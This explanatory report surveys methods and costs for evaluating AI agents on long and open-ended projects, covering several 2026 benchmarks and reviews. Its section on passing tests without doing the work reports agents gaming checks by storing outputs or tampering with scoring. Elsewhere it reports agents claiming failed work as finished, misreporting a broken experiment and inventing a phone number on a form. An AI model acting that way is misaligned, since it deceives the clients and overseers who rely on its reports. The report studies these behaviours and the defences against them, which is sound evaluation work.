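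The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is rarely quite true. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) groups the second suite's roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of similar tasks. If the 84 tasks came in 28 families of three, and an agent always passed or failed a whole family, the standard error would be 8.7 points rather than 5.

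METR's suite has too few hard, long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon precisely. METR estimated the horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide range to the small number of very long tasks, many of which have human completion times that are guesses, and to the model's ability to solve most of the suite already. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

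According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

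Testers can save money most easily on baselines, the timed human attempts that show how long tasks are. A tester could time people on a random 20 of the 84 tasks and use the results to correct estimates for the rest. For 40-hour tasks with three baselines each, this would cost $240,000 instead of $1 million. The standard error of an agent's success rate would stay the same, because that rate doesn't depend on how long people took. Estimates of task length would be less certain, but probably good enough to separate week-long projects from month-long ones.

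Comparing two models on the same tasks takes fewer tasks than measuring either model's success rate precisely, because an unusually easy set tends to raise both scores and so changes the gap between them less. Developers can use these comparisons to track progress, but a claim that a system is general depends on its actual success rate.

### How MirrorCode avoids much of the cost

Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode, a benchmark that takes its tasks from existing software. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. METR helped fund the work and published early results in April 2026. Rein (2026) presented them in *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. The full benchmark followed in June.

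The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can give the original any command and see the output, but it has no internet access. It has to design the new program's structure itself, since it has no code to translate line by line.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original. The agent can check its work against the visible tests any number of times, but on average 34% of the tests are hidden, and an agent that only stored the right output for each visible test would fail those. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test.

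This design removes much of the work of writing and checking a task. The original program serves as both the specification and the answer key, and its existence shows that the task is possible. The testers can adapt many of their tests from the original developers' tests. They can also ask for each program in six programming languages, which turns the 22 public programs into 132 tasks. These tasks are not independent, though, because much of the work is figuring out what the program does, which is the same in every language.

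Gotree is a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the human work would cost $8,000 to $68,000.

This run counted as a failure under the benchmark's rule, although the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and got only one detail of a rarely used date command wrong. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair, and a client would probably accept the program and ask for one correction. The overall scores may therefore understate how well agents do this kind of work.

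MirrorCode did not remove the cost of human baselines. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* reports that it wasn't possible to get them for the benchmark, so its task lengths are guesses, including the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for gotree. Gotree would be a long project at either end of that range, but the range is too wide to tell whether an agent can do work that takes a person a month. It also leaves the agent's speed unclear, since finishing in 14 hours is about 6 times as fast as taking two working weeks and 49 times as fast as taking 17.

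The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at the launch, 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. If each of the 25 programs counts as one task, the standard error of that score could be as large as 10 points. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so this mid-2026 score is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

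Epoch AI's current leaderboard can't be compared directly with the launch results because it drops the small programs and tests agents on 15 medium and large ones, usually in both Go, a common language, and Ada, a much rarer one. Each agent gets three attempts at each of the 30 resulting tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Ninety attempts would cost about $23,000 per model at gotree's price and $234,000 at the price of the 19-day run. That is still far less than paying people to do months of work, but the cost recurs with every new model.

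#### Contamination and the kind of work it tests

Most of the programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI checked whether models had memorised the programs. Agents rebuilt several that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did, which suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. Asking for the program in Ada probably makes copying harder, but a model that remembers how the original is organised would still have an advantage.

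Three of the 25 programs are private, and two of those are on the leaderboard. So few programs can't give a reliable separate score, so they can't show how much memorisation matters. The public programs may also become less useful as people post solutions online.

MirrorCode also covers a narrow kind of work. All the programs run from a command line and produce text that a computer can compare exactly, which leaves out websites, games and most software operated with a mouse. The agent never has to decide what the program should do or find out what a customer wants. Whenever it is unsure, it can run the original program and get a correct answer immediately, and the visible tests help it find its mistakes. Agents recover from errors best under these conditions. An engineer who builds a new product over several months has no finished copy to consult, so a high score on MirrorCode is much better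 evidence that an agent can carry out a large, fully specified job than that it can manage an ordinary software project.

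## How finished projects are scored

A finished project's result can depend heavily on the scoring method. Claude Opus 4.7's version of gotree failed MirrorCode because of one test in 2,001, but it would have scored 99.95% if the benchmark gave a point for each test passed.

Automatic scoring uses tests or programs, with no human judgement. In holistic scoring, people decide whether they could use the work as it stands. The first three methods in the table are mainly automatic, and all four suit projects with a stated goal.

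| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on final tests | Whether the finished work passes every check | How close a failure came, and any fault the tests don't cover | Writing strict tests that still accept any valid solution |
| Partial credit for stages | How much of the project works | Whether the missing part makes the rest useless | Writing separate checks for every stage |
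| Score against running time | How much further an agent gets with more time | Whether any of the scores is good enough | Very long runs, scored many times |
| Holistic scoring | Whether someone would use the work | Faults the reviewer overlooks | Skilled people's time for every submission |

### Pass or fail on final tests

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One is to translate Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers, into another programming language, and another is to build a working copy of the chat service Slack. Agents get 2 to 10 hours, depending on the project.

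For most projects, the agent can run some visible tests while it works, but the final score depends on stricter hidden tests, about 3,600 for Kubernetes. Some programs must give the same results as an existing one, and some must also run fast enough. For four projects, an AI model uses the finished product as a user would and grades the interface. The project's score is the lower of this grade and its test result, so a bad interface fails the project even if everything else works. Before accepting a project, Desai and colleagues confirmed that a human-written solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed.

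Each of 13 combinations of model and harness ran five times on each project, for 1,300 runs in all. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which both have successors, so current models may do better.

Passing checks like these is strong evidence that the agent did the job, but failing them is much less informative. Desai and colleagues classified 526 failures by cause. In 42% the submitted code didn't work, in 31% the agent ran out of time, and in 15% it tried to cheat. In most of the rest it stopped too early. The scoring rule treats all of these the same. Some of the timeouts may be due to the test's design, because agents weren't told how long they had.

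Long projects make it harder to write fair tests. If all the tests are hidden, the instructions have to mention every detail a test might check, or a reasonable solution could fail. If all the tests are visible, an agent can write code that does nothing except pass them. Desai and colleagues mostly use a mix of hidden and visible tests for this reason.

Rerunning the tests costs little, but some attempts cost hundreds of dollars, and a full round costs tens of thousands. An attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average, with a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877 million. The model wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens, and most of the rest were earlier material that the harness sent to it again at each step.

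### Partial credit for stages

Partial credit lets a tester distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that got nowhere. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 46 tasks into parts and gives each part a score *r* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*. The task's score is the weighted average, Σ*wr* / Σ*w*. The weights are equal by default, though the final goal sometimes gets more. Some parts are marked right or wrong, while others can earn a fraction, for example when an agent reproduces a published figure but some values are slightly off.

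Li and colleagues tested 17 models with a limit of 90 minutes per task and counted a task as solved at a score of 0.95 or more. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that level, while 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress, which would not have counted under a pass-or-fail rule. Ten models got no perfect scores, so they would have tied under a strict rule.

Grok 4.5 did best, solving 28.3% of the tasks and scoring 0.51 on average. The test included no Claude or GPT-6 series models, so these results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

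The average score is useful for comparing weak agents but is easy to misread. Suppose a clinic asks two agents to build an appointment system in five stages.

| Stage | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the patient records | Works | Works |
| Show free appointments | Works | Works |
| Let patients book online | Works | Works |
| Prevent double bookings | Fails | Works |
| Send reminders | Works | Fails |
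| **Score with equal weights** | 80% | 80% |
| **Score if double bookings count four times** | 50% | 87.5% |
| **Could the clinic use it?** | No | Yes, if staff phone patients |

When all stages have equal weight, both versions look nearly done, but the clinic can't open with a system that gives two patients the same appointment. Giving that stage more weight separates the two versions, but a score of 50% still suggests that Version A is half as good as a working system. It may be less than half finished, because if the fault lies in how the calendar stores bookings, somebody may have to rebuild stages that already passed.

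Agents can also mistake nearly finished work for finished work. Li and colleagues found 14 runs in which the agent stopped by itself with a score of at least 0.75 but below the passing level. On one legal task, seven different models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with roughly 20 minutes left. The software company Zapier found the same problem in AutomationBench, its test of office workflows. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an analysis in which GPT-5.4 had reported the task as done in 84% of its failures. A client who receives such work has to find the faults without being warned that there are any. Zapier ranks models by strict pass or fail and uses partial credit only for diagnosis, which seems right.

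Awarding partial credit can be inexpensive. Programs grade the work in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, and an attempt costs about $11 on average, or roughly $500 for one model on all 46 tasks. Building the tasks costs more. Li and colleagues created 120 candidates to get 46 they could use, and each task needs checks that measure real progress.

The 90-minute limit helps keep the cost low, but it also affects what the score means. Of the unsolved runs that Li and colleagues sorted by how they ended, 79% ran out of time while the agent was still working. These runs were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model, but a score at 90 minutes doesn't show whether the agent was stuck or just slow.

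### Score against running time

One approach is to let the agent continue and keep scoring its work. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, has 134 tasks and gives an agent at least 12 hours for each. The tasks include scientific problems, large software projects, mathematical proofs and games, and the recorded expert effort averages 57 hours per task.

The agent can submit its work to a hidden judge at any point, get feedback and keep working. The judge may return test results, a game score or a critique like a client's. At fixed intervals, the software also scores a snapshot of the work without notifying the agent. The result is a curve of the best score so far against running time.

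ByteDance Seed averaged these curves over all the tasks and fitted the formula *S*(*t*) = *S*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (*t*<sub>mid</sub>/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>). Here *t* is the running time, *S*<sub>max</sub> is the score the agent would approach with unlimited time, *t*<sub>mid</sub> is the time it takes to reach half that score, and *β* controls how steep the rise is. If *S*<sub>max</sub> is 60 points, *t*<sub>mid</sub> is three hours and *β* is 1, the agent scores 20 points after 90 minutes, 30 after three hours, 48 after 12 hours and about 53 after 24. A test that stopped at 90 minutes would show only a third of what the agent could eventually do, while extending a test from 12 hours to 24 would add only about five points.

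The formula fits the averages closely, with an *R*² of at least 0.997 for all five models tested, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is partly expected, because a best score so far can never fall, averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the bumps, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can follow many smooth rising curves. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for this one. The forecasts are better evidence, since curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point.

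The formula predicts individual projects poorly, because agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. A company with one important project can't rely on the average curve to decide whether another day of running time is worthwhile. The curve also leaves out any damage an agent does after its best submission. If an agent submitted its best work at six hours and then broke it, its score at 12 hours would still be the six-hour score.

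Longer attempts don't always get better results. When Desai and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. This is compatible with the EdgeBench curves because agents that get into trouble tend to keep working, so the longest attempts include many of the worst ones, even if each agent's best score rises as it works.

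*EdgeBench* reports that agents did better in one continuous run than when they restarted from scratch several times, so a tester can't replace a 12-hour run with several short ones.

With this method, running one model three times for 12 hours on every task takes 4,824 hours, or 201 days if the runs happen one after another. The resulting curve shows only how the score changes, so someone still has to decide what score would make the work usable.

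### Holistic scoring at Epoch AI

Employers usually judge finished work by whether they can use it. In November 2026, Epoch AI judged Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models this way on tasks its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 and Astra nevertheless lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

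A model can do much of a job and still fail. In an earlier round in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Reviewers scored the work against a rubric, a list of what they would expect from a human colleague. The best models then, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

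A test could easily miss some of the faults. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the report contained results, but only someone who understood the experiment would have seen that the finding was wrong.

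On a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a graph with too much information to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. Hong and colleagues say models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

These results are only indirect evidence about long projects, because they cover one small research organisation and a graphic or a short article may take less than a working day. The choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and Epoch AI has now partly automated that work. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Testers should keep solved tasks in the count, or at least report how many they have removed.

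The main expense is people's time. If reviewers needed two hours per submission in the earlier example of 84 projects with six runs each, they would spend 1,008 hours on each model. At $100 an hour, that is about $101,000, close to the $126,000 that the example assumed for running the agents. Unlike the tests, the reviews have to be paid for again with each new model.

### METR's comparison of tests and reviewers

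The Epoch AI results can't show how far holistic scores differ from automatic ones, because nobody scored the same work both ways. METR has done this twice for software, each time asking reviewers whether a project could merge the agent's code into its official version.

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 15, from one model | 296, from five models |
| Reviewers | METR | Four people who maintain the projects |
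| Average size of the human version | More than 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Result | None ready to merge | About half of those that passed the tests not ready to merge |

In the first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

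A harsh reviewer could produce a result like that even if the work was good. The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), therefore had maintainers of three well-known projects review code without telling them whether a person or an AI had written it. The code included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

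METR used that figure to adjust the models' scores. If reviewers would merge 34% of a model's submissions, for example, METR divides by 68% and reports 50%. After this adjustment, success rates were still 24 percentage points lower when judged by reviewers than by tests (the standard error was 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejected code had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Other submissions passed the tests but broke something else in the software or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't claim this was the best the models could do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally get comments and revise their code. The newest model in the comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

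None of this work was long, and it is unclear how the gap changes with length. The first comparison had much larger changes and a worse result, as one would expect if large submissions have more room for faults that the tests don't cover. But it also used a weaker model, different reviewers and only 15 submissions.

METR's reviewers looked at some failed submissions, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This suggests that evaluators could save money by having people review only the work that passes the tests. In the example of 84 projects, if 30% of the runs passed, reviewers would assess about 151 submissions instead of 504, and the cost would fall from about $101,000 to $30,000. With thousands of tests per project, wrongful failures are probably more common than METR found for small changes, so reviewers should also see near-misses such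 as gotree.

A benchmark can automatically test some of what reviewers care about by giving the agent more work on the same project. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each task is a series of large requests, and the agent starts each one from the code it wrote for the previous ones. If that code is badly organised, the later requests should be harder to complete. People want tidy code because it is easier to build on, and this tests that more directly than a formatting check would.

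### Passing tests without doing the work

An agent can also get too high a score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. It might find the answers, store the expected outputs instead of calculating them, secretly run the original program it was supposed to rebuild, or tamper with the scoring software. METR excluded several runs from its first comparison because the agent had found the human developer's solution online.

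Long projects give an agent more time to look for ways around the checks. Desai and colleagues found at least one apparent attempt in 13.8% of the SWE-Marathon runs. In 10.2% of runs, the submitted work contained a clear attempt. The rate ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The harness also seems to matter, since cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in one harness and 24% in another.

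Evaluators can look for weaknesses before the test begins. Desai and colleagues had one agent try to pass each task by cheating, and they repaired any task where it succeeded. They also cut off internet access for six tasks. Li and colleagues based most of the marks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench on hidden cases that differ from the visible ones, with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. Like MirrorCode's hidden tests, these cases catch agents that have only stored answers.

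After the test, evaluators can read the record of what the agent did. Desai and colleagues used a language model to help give every run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 meant the agent had taken a first suspicious step, such as opening a solution file, and 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. They found 132 such submissions, and none had passed.

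This is good evidence that the defences stop the kinds of cheating that Desai and colleagues know how to recognise, but it can't show that no cheating succeeded. If an agent cheated and neither the tests nor the audit detected it, its run would appear in the results as an honest pass. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums.

### Disagreement between graders

Human reviewers are harder to fool in these ways, but they don't always agree with one another. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of code that real projects had already merged, so a model as good as the original developers would also have scored about 68%. A reader who took 100% as the human level would greatly underrate that model.

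Most of the disagreement between the reviewers and the original decisions was about whether good work was good enough. On average, the reviewers thought the human-written changes were 90% of the way to being ready to merge. Some of the disagreement probably had nothing to do with the reviewers' judgement, because the changes were old and the reviewers didn't have the automatic checks they would normally use.

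Disagreement on that scale is too small to explain Epoch AI's October result. If a model's work were as good as those human-written changes, and Epoch AI's reviewers accepted such work 68% of the time, the chance that they would reject all 11 pieces would be 0.32¹¹, or about four in a million. Even if the decisions weren't fully independent, the work must have had real faults.

When two models have similar scores, the comparison between them depends more on who does the grading. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having two people grade each project separately and a third settle any disagreement. They should also mix in unlabelled human work, as METR did, and publish how often the graders accept it. Dividing a model's score by that rate corrects for strict graders, but only if they are equally strict with human and model work.

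#### Models as graders

Evaluators increasingly use models for some of the grading, because a model costs much less than an expert and can read every step of a long run. SWE-Marathon relies on them to judge interfaces, detect cheating and classify failures. GPT-5.5 classified the failures, although it was also one of the models being tested. Its classifications show no obvious bias towards itself, since it attributed a large share of its own failures to cheating, but a model from another developer would have been a better choice.

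A larger concern is that a model grader may miss the same faults as the agent it is grading. GPT-6 Astra treated a mistake in its own experiment as a discovery, and a similar model grading the report might have made the same error. METR considers it an open question how well models can replace other scoring methods on messy or subjective tasks.

The interface checks in SWE-Marathon limit this risk because the lower of the two results counts. If the model grades too generously, a project that failed the other tests still fails, though a bad interface can still pass. Evaluators who want to use a model as the only grader should first compare its grades with those of skilled people on a sample of the same projects. That sample should include work that looks finished but has known faults, like Astra's report, because a model is most likely to misgrade such work.

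## Projects with no fixed end or answer key

An open-ended project has no answer key or fixed end, and the person or agent doing it has to decide what to do and when it is good enough. Hidden tests, stage checks and reviewers' rubrics compare finished work with what the tester wanted before the work began, but some clients don't know exactly what they want, and part of the job is to work it out.

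Whether a project is open-ended doesn't depend on its length or difficulty. Choosing a research question is open-ended work, even if it takes a doctoral student only an hour. Porting a program to another language may take a programmer a month, but it isn't open-ended because the original program determines what the new one must do. Mathematicians failed for decades to solve the invariant subspace problem, but it wasn't open-ended either, because the question stayed the same and a checked proof ended the work.

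Suppose a town library asks an analyst to find out why visits have fallen and to do something about it. Four features make this project open-ended, and each makes it harder to use as a test.

| Feature | In the library project | Problem for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The analyst could look into opening hours, the children's section or the bus route | Two agents may end up doing different jobs |
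| Deciding when to stop | One more survey would always add something | The work has no definite length |
| Many acceptable results | Longer Saturdays and a homework club might both help | There is no single answer to compare with |
| Slow or unclear feedback | Visits may take a year to recover, and new housing nearby could be the reason | Nobody can tell quickly whether the work succeeded |

A project with no fixed end has no single human working time that testers can use to measure its length. One good analyst might hand in a report after three days and another after three weeks. Testers can instead give people and agents the same amount of time and compare the results, as METR did in RE-Bench.

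A battery can include very long tasks but no open-ended ones. The newsletter Understanding AI describes METR's tasks, like those of most AI benchmarks, as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Models may do better on such tasks because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can recognise success at once. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where that is hard. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue more generally that developers can optimise for any task precise enough for a benchmark. A battery of only checkable tasks may therefore consist mostly of the kind of work that models have practised.

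### Simulated businesses

Evaluators can test open-ended work without relying on anyone's opinion by having an agent run a simulated company and scoring it by how much money the company has at the end.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a start-up for one simulated year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. The agent picks contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and pays wages that rise with every completed contract. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who offer high pay but add work after the agent accepts, until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The penalty for missing it is 35% of the advertised reward, so a failed $40,000 contract costs $14,000 on top of the wages.

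The agent has to identify the dishonest clients from its own failures, which is hard because a missed deadline can also mean that the agent chose the wrong employees or gave them too much to do. It sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes, so if it doesn't write down which client cheated it, it may accept another contract from the same client a few weeks later. How much a model used its notes was the strongest predictor of success, but in two-thirds of the runs the notes contained no list of clients to avoid.

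Five of the 12 models finished the year with more than $200,000 on average, but only three did so consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, $1.27 million. GLM-5, an open model, averaged $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the cost. The best models committed early to one or two clients. Repeated work for a client builds trust, which can cut the work in later contracts by up to half, so the agent can complete more of them each month. Models that spread their work across many clients never got this benefit, and the wages they paid outgrew their income.

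Each model had only three runs, which is few for a claim about consistency. A model that makes money in 80% of simulated years would do so in all three runs only about half the time.

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a larger simulation using data from Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. The agent can run up to four online stores at once. It chooses from 6,886 products, bargains with 576 suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns, while promotions, natural disasters and supply problems change what customers want. Most of the team work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max-Preview was one of the models they tested.

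| | YC-Bench | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Models and runs | 12 models, 3 runs each | 18 models, 5 runs each |
| Starting money | $200,000 | ¥100,000 |
| Hidden danger | Dishonest clients (about a third of contracts) | Fraudulent suppliers (about a quarter of suppliers) |
| Best average result | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6) | ¥1.43 million (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Growth of the starting money | 6.4 times | 14.3 times |
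| Bankruptcy | Several models in at least one run | Four models in some of their runs |

Most models in E-Commerce Bench showed little sign of learning from experience. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. A buyer who remembers earlier deals should be able to negotiate a lower price over the year, but 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of doing so.

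A simulated year also takes much less than a year of work. In E-Commerce Bench, checking the bank balance takes ten simulated minutes, and messaging suppliers takes 30. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the year in 432 turns. If a person needed five minutes per turn, which is only a guess, the year would take 36 hours, which is still a long project.

### Whether a profit figure closes the task

Fan and colleagues distinguish episodic tasks, which end when the agent reaches a goal, from continuing tasks, which have no natural end and in which the agent accumulates a score. They count running a business as continuing, but both simulations stop on a fixed date, and the agent's goal is to finish with as much money as possible. The agent doesn't choose the goal or decide when the work is done, so the simulations lack two of the four features of open-endedness.

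The agent is scored on a year's profit, which many strategies can produce, and it may not find out for weeks that it chose badly. The tester doesn't need an answer key, because profit can be measured without knowing what the best possible year looks like. Scoring by profit removes most of the task's open-endedness, but the task is still a good test of planning when feedback comes late.

Money is a convenient score but has no obvious pass mark. In YC-Bench, an agent has to do something right to end above $200,000, since wages would drain a company that accepted no contracts. But a competent manager might make far more. Testers would need to know how much skilled people earn in the same simulated year before using either simulation to support a claim of generality.

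A single total can also hide how the agent made its money. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but finished in the middle on profit. Fan and colleagues therefore report six other measures alongside the total. These give a fuller picture, but somebody then has to decide how much fraud is acceptable for a given profit, and scoring by profit was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

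GPT-5.6 Sol's fourteenfold return would meet the tenfold target in Mustafa Suleyman's test, but Suleyman meant real money, and people in real markets invent new tricks. When Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers, the shop eventually made a weekly profit, but Kapoor and colleagues report that people also manipulated the agent into giving away stock. In E-Commerce Bench, by contrast, customers follow a fixed formula and suppliers follow fixed bargaining rules, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words.

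The fixed rules make runs repeatable and reduce the role of luck in comparisons between models, but they also make it easier to train for the test. Both simulations are open source, so a developer could have a model play the same kind of simulated year thousands of times. High scores after that practice would be weak evidence that the model could run a business with unfamiliar rules.

### Judgement that experts rate

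When a project has no numerical result such as profit, testers can ask experts to rate the work. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

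Designing an evaluation is open-ended in all four ways. The designer has to choose what to measure and decide when the design is finished. Many designs could be good, and researchers may not know how good one is until they have used it. METR's staff are well placed to judge because designing evaluations is their job.

The best models are now close to METR's minimum standard for this work. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both statements could be true if a design can barely meet the standard without being worth running. METR's labels are probably the better guide because they show the models' current level and how it has changed, while "useful" may be a journalist's summary of a more detailed scale.

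The verdict is hard to interpret without knowing how METR's staff would judge human designs, since researchers discard many of their own ideas too. If the staff found only one human proposal in ten useful, a model that matched people would still have no useful proposals in a batch of ten 35% of the time. METR could make the comparison by mixing in unlabelled human proposals, as it did in its code reviews.

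Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This task probably isn't open-ended, even though experts in philosophy rarely agree on an answer. In September, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) gave it a similar-sounding test using a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. If the November task works the same way, the existing ratings serve as an answer key. The model doesn't choose a question or decide when to stop, and each argument probably takes a person minutes rather than days. The task still tests the ability to tell a good argument from a bad one, which open-ended work requires. As with the code reviews, the fair standard for a model is how closely experts agree with one another, not perfect agreement.

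Ratings are also poor at showing trends. METR can say that the length of checkable tasks that models complete has doubled because hours are equal units counted from zero, but ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above the bar" don't show how many times better one submission is than another. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Testers could at least have reviewers rate some old submissions again alongside the new ones, without marking them as old. Otherwise, a change in the ratings could come from a change in the reviewers.

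### Studying a few real projects closely

Sayash Kapoor told reporters that METR's move towards more creative tasks was a welcome change. *Open-World Evaluations*, a paper he led, goes further in the same direction. It proposes that researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, preferably in a real setting, and study in detail what it does. People may step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent, such as a check that the user is human. The main result is a written analysis of the agent's logs, which record its actions and reasoning, rather than the success rate a benchmark would report.

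Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world" mostly to describe where a project takes place and how researchers study it, so a project can be open-world without being open-ended. Their survey includes MirrorCode, in which every program has an exact answer. Open-world evaluation is still one of the few methods that can handle open-ended projects, because it doesn't require anyone to write a complete marking scheme in advance.

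The table gives some of the cases they describe, from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models would probably do better on most of them.

| Project | Time and cost | What the agents achieved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 2 weeks, about $20,000 | Compiled large real programs | Produced inefficient code |
| Web browser (Cursor) | 1 week, about $10,000 to $50,000 | Displayed real websites | Far from production quality |
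| iPhone app (Kapoor and colleagues) | 10 days, about $1,000 | Published an app on Apple's App Store | Invented a phone number |
| AI Village | Months, about $50,000 a year | Built word games and started a newsletter | Made things up and got stuck in loops |
| Pokémon game | Weeks, cost not disclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Spent about 80 hours stuck in one place |

#### An app that needed Apple's approval

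Kapoor and colleagues ran the iPhone project as the first experiment in CRUX, a programme of regular open-world evaluations. They wanted to know whether an agent could complete the non-programming parts of publishing software, such as filling in Apple's forms and writing a privacy policy, so they asked only for a simple app.

The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple in about 45 minutes, at a cost of $25. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole run cost roughly $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had replied. The ten days were therefore mostly waiting, so they are little evidence of how much work an agent can sustain. Partway through, the agent switched to cheaper methods without being prompted, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

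People intervened five times. Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards or a software crash caused four of these interventions, and the agent caused the other by losing track of login details it already had. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded only a success, but the researchers read the logs and found that the agent had made up a phone number for a form instead of asking them for one. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store screenshots contain formatting errors that Apple's reviewers let through.

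#### The C compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The goal was clear, and the agents' compiler could be tested against GCC, an established C compiler. But a compiler can always be made faster or more reliable, so the project had no obvious end.

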